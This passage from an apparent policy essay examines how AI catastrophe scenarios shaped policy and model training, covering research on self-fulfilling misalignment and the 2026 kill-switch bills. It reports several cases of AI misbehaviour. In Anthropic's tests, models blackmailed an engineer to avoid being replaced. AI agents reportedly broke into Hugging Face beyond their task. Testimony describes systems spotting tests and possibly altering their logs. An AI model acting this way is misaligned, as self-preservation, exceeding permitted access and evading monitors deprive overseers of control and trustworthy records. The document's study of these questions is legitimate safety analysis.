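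Alarm can also increase a danger by giving more people access to the means of causing it. The anthrax in the 2001 letters appears to have come from an American biodefence laboratory. The government responded partly by funding much more biodefence research, so more people learned to handle dangerous pathogens.

An AI scenario can describe what failed and who had to respond without explaining the method or suggesting that any amateur could repeat it. Before publication, a specialist in misuse should check whether the text would save an attacker time. If an exercise exposes a real weakness, the organisers should first tell the system's owner and agree on a date for publishing the weakness, perhaps 90 days later.

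### Making a rival look further ahead

In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", a coming Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. The Sputnik launch in October 1957 had shown that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to reach that far. A month later, a panel of outside experts warned President Eisenhower in the secret Gaither report that American bombers would soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. In 1958 intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. Parts of these warnings reached the newspapers, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

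In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 missile launchers, which meant the United States was ahead. By then Kennedy had asked Congress for money to speed up missile production, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The 1958 figure described what the Soviet Union could build if it made a great effort. Politicians repeated this scenario as a forecast of what it would have. There was reason for caution, because the Soviet government was secretive and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles. The estimate doesn't fully explain the American build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the build-up continued because the armed services and many members of Congress wanted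 the missiles anyway.

A scenario about AI can provoke a similar reaction. In Cyber Surprise, another exercise in RAND's Day After AGI series, players favoured an aggressive response to a Chinese lead. Real officials might choose differently. But Predd and colleagues explain that RAND intends each scenario to be both a crisis and a signpost on the path to a transformed future. Officials who have rehearsed such a moment may be quicker to believe it has arrived.

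Organisers can guard against this by presenting the rival's lead as an intelligence report that might be wrong. If analysts give the report a 40% chance of being right, an attack on the rival's data centres would be a response to a lead that probably doesn't exist, while better security at American laboratories would be useful either way. In the last round, organisers could tell half of the groups that the rival was never ahead and ask them to list the decisions they would reverse.

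### Stories that AI systems learn from

Language models learn to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which includes novels about murderous computers and reports on how AI might deceive people. If a model learns from these how an AI is expected to behave, warnings about misbehaviour could help to cause it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner urged developers to avoid "the dark irony of creating evil AI" as a result of people worrying about it.

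*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers trained four versions of a small model, with 6.9 billion adjustable values, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In two versions, about 1% of the text was invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI behaved badly or well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one in thousands of imagined situations. The invented documents covered the situations in the first column of results below, but not those in the second.

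| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered | Harmful choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, and stories of good behaviour had a large one. Only the larger effect carried over to new situations. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as frightening discussion, so this does not show that catastrophe stories were the cause. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The team trained each version only once and tested it by having it choose between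 two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested some of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. Models were trained on about 340 million tokens of either good or bad behaviour, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. They still differed on the multiple-choice questions, but by less than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of model scored about the same on most tests, and neither scored worse than a model that had read no extra documents. All three had similar average scores when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks with some independence.

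The strongest evidence for concern comes from tests Anthropic published in 2025, in which AI models working for a fictional company could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The tests were themselves a kind of catastrophe scenario, and Willison (2026) quotes a member of the Anthropic team as saying that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Euronews (2026) reported in May that Anthropic blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil.

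The technical account is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time had consisted of conversations. They think that in a test where Claude acted alone, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI had a different name. Training on stories about admirable AI, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that such stories can help, but it doesn't prove that stories about harmful AI caused the problem. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test.

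Stories about people can also change how AI models behave. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 additional training on 6,000 short stories about people, including 100 in which a helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave such advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled them, such as helpful ones. A fictional courteous assistant that turns against its users might therefore be a worse influence than a fictional killer robot, although stories have far less effect when scattered across the internet than when concentrated in a small training set.

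Before the 2026 experiments, the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* supplied one of the test situations used by Tice and colleagues, explained why it continued to write such scenarios. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model far more than pretraining does. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which invented documents about Claude cheating on tasks made Claude cheat more, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. It also calls any one scenario "a drop in the ocean" and says that developers could leave such texts out or add stories about AI behaving well.

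The argument about scale holds up well. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of text depicting bad behaviour, equivalent to nearly 80,000 scenarios of 50,000 words each, to raise the rate of harmful choices by six percentage points. Even a scenario that thousands of websites discuss would be a small fraction of that. The argument about post-training is weaker, because Anthropic's results suggest that pretraining can still matter where safety training has a gap, a possibility that a commenter on the AI Futures Project's post had raised. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a related concern from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the problem may become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AI, because existing writing about superhuman AI is much darker. None of these experiments could test whether that would happen.

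Most of the precautions are for developers to take. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes three: filtering out harmful stories, labelling them as bad during training, and adding good ones. Filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic text. Writers can make filtering easier by putting the same identifying phrase on every page. They can also avoid naming a fictional villain after a real model, and include scenes in which an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it for good reasons, as many of the successful documents did. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning belong in a separate file, because Tice and colleagues warn that a model could learn from them when someone is watching.

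### The cost of saying nothing

The AEC did not publish its update of WASH-740, which Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had requested in 1964, and later refused to give it to anti-nuclear campaigners or to Senator Mike Gravel. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that the new damage estimates were even worse, simply because reactors had become larger. The AEC hoped to show that such accidents were very unlikely, but one contractor could say only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of a reactor's operation, which would allow up to two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method gave probabilities so small that the AEC's staff didn't believe them.

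Keeping the update secret did not protect the industry. Opponents still quoted the 1957 figures, which Time magazine said had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called the original study an "albatross around our necks".

The AEC had promised Gravel an entirely new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead one. His team estimated the chance of an accident by tracing how failures of individual parts could combine. Critics found so many faults in the 1975 report that the nuclear regulator partly rejected it in 1979. Yet the report had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island that year. A study in 1965 would have been cruder, but publishing the update could have exposed its methods to criticism and started work on better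 ones several years earlier.

Most of the harm in the older cases came from things an author or official could have changed without hiding the danger, such as a claim that weapons were easy to make. The same seems true of AI so far. The measured effect of frightening stories on models is small, and developers have ways to counter it. If authors stopped writing about loss of control, officials would still have to decide how to regulate AI, and they would hear more from companies proposing their own remedies. A commenter who agreed with Turner's warning likewise said the risk does not mean people should never have written the texts.

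## What AI scenarios have changed so far

Stories about AI disasters have reached officials for about a decade, long enough to judge whether they changed policy, using the same tests as for *The Day After*. The first case is a short film about drones.

### *Slaughterbots* and the talks on autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released *Slaughterbots* on 12 November 2017. In this dramatisation of under eight minutes, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks viewers to support a ban. The film quickly passed two million views on YouTube.

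The film *Slaughterbots* was deliberately released the same week that a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons first met in Geneva, and campaigners showed it there. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Unlike most dramatizations, the film offered diplomats a remedy that their forum could adopt.

But the film did not cause the talks. Governments had discussed the subject informally since 2014, and in December 2016, eleven months before the film came out, they decided to set up the expert group. A coalition of campaigners had been calling for a ban since 2013.

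The film's effect on what followed is also hard to find. In 2019 the group adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty, and Russia, the United States, India and Israel have all resisted one at various times. Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024 the assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations.

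The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a treaty by 2026, and the expert group's mandate required it to finish its work in time for a review conference that November. No treaty restricting autonomous weapons was in force by late 2026, nine years after the film.

Some specialists disputed the film's plausibility. The military analyst Paul Scharre argued in December 2017 that governments were not mass-producing such drones to kill civilians and that defences against them existed. Russell and others replied that he underestimated how cheaply attackers could build them. This dispute made little difference to the treaty, because the countries resisting it mostly wanted to keep their freedom to develop the weapons. They would probably have vetoed it even if the film had been more convincing. Drones have since killed large numbers of people in Ukraine, and countries still have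 not agreed on a treaty.

### The Situation Room exercise of 2022

In 2022, an exercise directly involved people who controlled policy. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, assembled officials from across the government to plan for an AI arms race between the United States and China. According to The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, they considered how the government would respond to possible outcomes from trade wars to real wars, and perhaps the arrival of AGI.

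In October of that year, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. This was one of the most important decisions any government has made on AI. Sullivan ran the exercise and supported the controls, so any influence the exercise had on them would have been direct.

Nothing public shows that the exercise led to the controls. Its results remain classified, and it is not clear whether officials held it before or after October. The Verge reports that Sullivan acknowledged the exercise did not consider that a later government might roll the controls back. This suggests that the controls may have come first, or that officials had at least settled on them. Players still deciding whether to have export controls would have had little reason to think about their repeal, although the organisers may simply have overlooked it.

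The controls also had earlier causes. The Trump administration had restricted sales of chips and equipment to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC from 2019. In March 2021 a national commission on AI recommended limiting exports of chipmaking equipment to keep China's industry at least two generations behind. The controls would very probably have looked similar without the exercise. A declassified date for the exercise and a memorandum citing its findings would be enough to change that judgement.

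The omission Sullivan described mattered in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a chip more powerful than those the controls had permitted. Participants in a later round of the exercise, set under a new president, could have considered what would remain if the controls were removed.

### What Vice President Vance said about *AI 2027*

The evidence that an AI scenario reached a leader is strongest for *AI 2027*, a date-by-date story of a race to superintelligence. Rodriguez reports that over a million people read it in its first few weeks. On 15 May 2025, six weeks after its publication, Douthat (2025) interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat then interviewed Vice President JD Vance in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025),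 published on 21 May.

Vance said he was worried about AI and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave the United States at the mercy of Chinese AI. He also said that the church, not the American government, was equipped to give moral leadership on AI.

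The scenario could have influenced Vance, since he confirmed within weeks that he had read it. In *AI #117*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Vance's comments on AI "remarkably good thoughts". Their tone was noticeably different from that of his speech in Paris that February, when he told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

People who want stricter AI policy disagree about what the interview showed. The optimists think *AI 2027* created an opportunity to change policy. Washington had treated new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so in their view a vice president who would even discuss a pause had already moved far from the usual position. They also think his doubt about China was reasonable, and that a proposal for checking whether both countries had stopped could have addressed it.

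On the other reading, nothing important had changed. Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China, and *AI 2027* may have encouraged this view by putting a Chinese rival only two months behind its American company. Officials will nearly always choose beating China over a pause.

Policy in the following months supports the second reading. The day after the interview appeared, the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The administration backed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In July the White House published an AI plan that focused on removing regulation and building data centres faster. It also called for testing advanced models for national security risks, but the government had run an institute for that purpose since 2023. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation.

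The hopeful reading of what Vance believed may still be right, but one interview cannot show how much his views had changed, because nobody had asked him the same questions in March. He may also have been more open to the subject because he had just met the new pope, who had made it one of his themes.

*AI 2027* was a prediction, so it offered the US vice president no next steps. He asked how anyone could get China to pause as well. *Plan A*, by the same team, gave their first detailed answer fourteen months later, proposing chip inspections and shared limits.

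### Traces in Congress

At a congressional hearing on 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He called it a nightmare scenario that "should be a wake-up call for Congress", and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require artificial general intelligence to follow human values and the law.

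Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* judged that members of Congress showed an awareness of AGI that would have been unthinkable months before. Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked about superintelligence as a threat to human existence. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas came closest to the concerns of *AI 2027*. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, he asked about strategic surprise from automated research and development, the scenario's turning point.

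The hearing took place twelve weeks after *AI 2027* came out, so the scenario could have influenced it. But Krishnamoorthi did not mention *AI 2027* in his opening statement. He relied on a 1999 film and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Moran could also have met the idea of automated research elsewhere, such as in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays that another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published in June 2024. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had already proposed a national programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

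Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Congress should set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI systems. Three months later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a testing programme at the Energy Department that would cover loss of control. The similarity between the request and the bill is stronger evidence of influence than a popular story and a general rise in concern, although the senators had been working on AI rules since 2023.

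The clearest example of planning for advanced AI in American law is the annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025. It required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must forecast developments that could lead to AGI and propose how the armed forces should adopt and govern systems more advanced than any in use, and how to limit their risks.

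The committee's resemblance in name to the AI Futures Project is almost no evidence of influence, because "futures" is a common word in military planning. Its task would suit readers of *AI 2027*, but it would equally suit readers of the 2024 commission's report, which also told Congress to take AGI seriously as a matter of national security. Without a drafter's notes or testimony, it is unclear whether the scenario was one of several causes or had no effect. The law is also a modest result, because a committee that writes forecasts does not restrict anyone.

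### What Kokotajlo asked the Senate for

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, which Hawley chaired. By then he had a real incident that made a better example than his own story. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and data.

In his opening talk, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) did not mention *AI 2027*. He described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "swarm" of about a thousand and warned that a company that automated its research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said the agents had known they were exceeding their task, although they had been through alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

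He then gave three reasons why such behaviour would become harder to notice. AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Developers are losing the ability to follow a system's thinking by reading its written reasoning. Systems that are very good at hacking could alter the records of their actions.

The first of Kokotajlo's two requests was for far more openness about what happens inside AI companies. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park while being forbidden to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

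The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested lowering that share to, for example, 10%. A company that did this would free 40% of its total computing power for customers, safety work or lower prices. He also said that if companies had really slowed down, measured progress towards automated research should slow too.

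The second request closely resembles a suggestion he made earlier while discussing *Plan A*, that companies should keep 80% of their computing power for customers. This is good evidence that work on a scenario can produce a proposal that its author later takes to legislators. It is weaker evidence that he was invited because of *AI 2027*, since he had been a well-known critic of OpenAI since resigning in 2024, and a subcommittee on disasters had an obvious reason to hear from him after the Hugging Face incident. The bills getting the most attention at the time dealt with shutting systems down, testing them and disclosing risks, and let companies decide how to divide their computing power.

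### Real incidents and the bills of 2026

The Hugging Face incident led to a bill faster than any scenario had. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu of California and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. By early August, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), events had turned the AI companies' competing plans for superintelligence from thought exercises into an urgent political fight.

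On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, warned on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by 2030. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

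Coxon's post was a warning rather than a scenario, because it did not say how the disaster would happen. It carried weight because of who wrote it and what he gave up, including his shares in the company. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for action. One wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a joint bill within a week.

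Most of the proposals that members promoted that month already existed.

| Proposal | First public | Main provision | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | September 2025 | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | July 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee |
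| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Draft in June 2026 | Large developers publish plans for catastrophic risks, and states lose some powers over AI | Sponsor's revised outline, without a new text |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | September 2026 | Companies build and control their own kill switch | Blocked in the Senate |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | September 2026 | A pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence | Not passed |

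The House had only four working days left before a six-week break for the midterm elections. On 14 September Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that companies could regulate themselves. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. By the next morning, eight days after Coxon's post, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the chance to act before the elections as "essentially shut".

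Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Kennedy had chosen a narrow bill because he thought a broad one would be impossible to pass before the elections, and probably after them.

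Alarming predictions also put some legislators off. A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee, partly because it would spare other committees from having to learn about AI.

More proposals appeared in October, but none won general agreement. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists a federal agency with an emergency switch, a plan for constant oversight of advanced models, a bill on liability and a public jobs programme, and predicted that none of these bills would pass that year. The main dispute was over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, which scenarios of AI catastrophe hardly address.

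The White House acted more quickly than Congress. In early October, within a month of Coxon's post, it announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The president had dismissed the danger shortly before. The task force gave the government a body to study the problem, but it placed no new duty on AI companies.

None of the bills in the table had become law by the start of December. Democrats had won control of the House starting in January, and Lieu had won a place in their leadership. He still hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act in the last weeks of the old Congress. If he failed, he would have to reintroduce it in 2027, when he would have more power over what the House debates.

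### Whether earlier scenarios shaped the proposals

The Kill Switch Act is the best bill for testing whether catastrophe scenarios have shifted policy, because shutting down a rogue AI is a familiar scene in fiction. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) connected the Senate debate to "Terminator" fears. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the act's provisions, which closely resemble those in two California bills. SB 1047 passed the state legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 became law in 2025.

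| Feature of the AI Kill Switch Act | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut their systems down | SB 1047 required this |
| Covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, at cloud prices | SB 1047 used the same figure and a similar calculation |
| Covers operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year | SB 53 has stricter duties for developers with revenue over $500 million |
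| Operators report incidents within 15 days | SB 53 gives developers 15 days |

These four similarities suggest that the drafters started from existing legislation, as legislators usually do. Two days is very little time to write such a bill, so Lieu and Moran had probably begun before OpenAI's disclosure. If so, the incident explains the bill's timing and publicity better than its contents.

The act's limits also suggest that *AI 2027* did not shape it. The act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous systems are those OpenBrain keeps for its own research. Someone drafting the bill with that scenario in mind would almost certainly have covered such systems.

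The same limits might have excluded the Hugging Face incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that it began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model the company had not released. So the bill's supporters could pass it in response to the incident and still leave the government without power over the next one like it. Someone who has written a scenario about internal AI systems could help by walking the staff working on the bill through it and asking at each step whether the department could issue an order.

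Scenarios may also have had an older and less direct influence. Organisations worried about human extinction from AI helped to write and promote SB 1047, and their members had been discussing disaster scenarios for years. If some of those discussions led to the shutdown requirement in 2024, they also contributed to the 2026 bill. This would be a good example of staff and advocates preparing a remedy long before there was a political opportunity to adopt it, but the influence could not be credited to any single scenario.

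### The companies' private exercises

AI companies are preparing for the next policy window with scenarios of their own. Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expected a large cyberattack that could cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The attack might come from AI agents escaping a company's internal tests or from a criminal using a released model. Many people in the industry thought such an event would happen within six to twelve months.

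The exercises cover the political reaction as much as the attack. The planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly but would struggle because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download capable models. Curi writes that the work is mainly a race to educate members of Congress. The executives know that regulation has little chance now, but they want to influence the laws that leaders will turn to after the disaster.

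An OpenAI spokesperson gave a milder account, saying that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of possible scenarios and that the company does not treat them as inevitable. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can rehearse its technical response and its approach to Congress in separate meetings, but OpenAI's statement does not address the political aim. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI had also recently closed its Preparedness team, which assessed the dangers of its models and ways to reduce them. Anthropic declined to comment.

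Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether the exercises have changed anything. OpenAI's public position shifted in 2026. Earlier in the year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to pay for AI testing without giving the government power to block a model, The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* reports. By September, the company was asking for mandatory federal safety rules before Congress adjourned in December, according to *AI doomsday fears mount as researchers warn of existential risks*. The break-ins, Coxon's resignation and the prospect of stricter state laws are enough to explain the shift, even if the exercises had no effect.

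Preparing a remedy before a disaster is sensible, and AI companies know things about their systems that legislators need to learn, but the companies also have an interest in which remedy Congress has ready. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. After a real attack, members of Congress with a few days to act might choose whichever draft was ready, much as Congress in 1957 had only one prepared answer to the danger of a reactor accident.

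A legislator who receives a company's draft law can ask about the scenario exercise behind it. The useful details are what the attack was, which powers the government lacked, and which remedies the players rejected. If the attacker was always an outside criminal, the draft may do little about a company that loses control of its own AI agents. Staff could rerun the afternoon exercise with such a company in place of the criminal and see whether the draft still gives anyone the authority to act.
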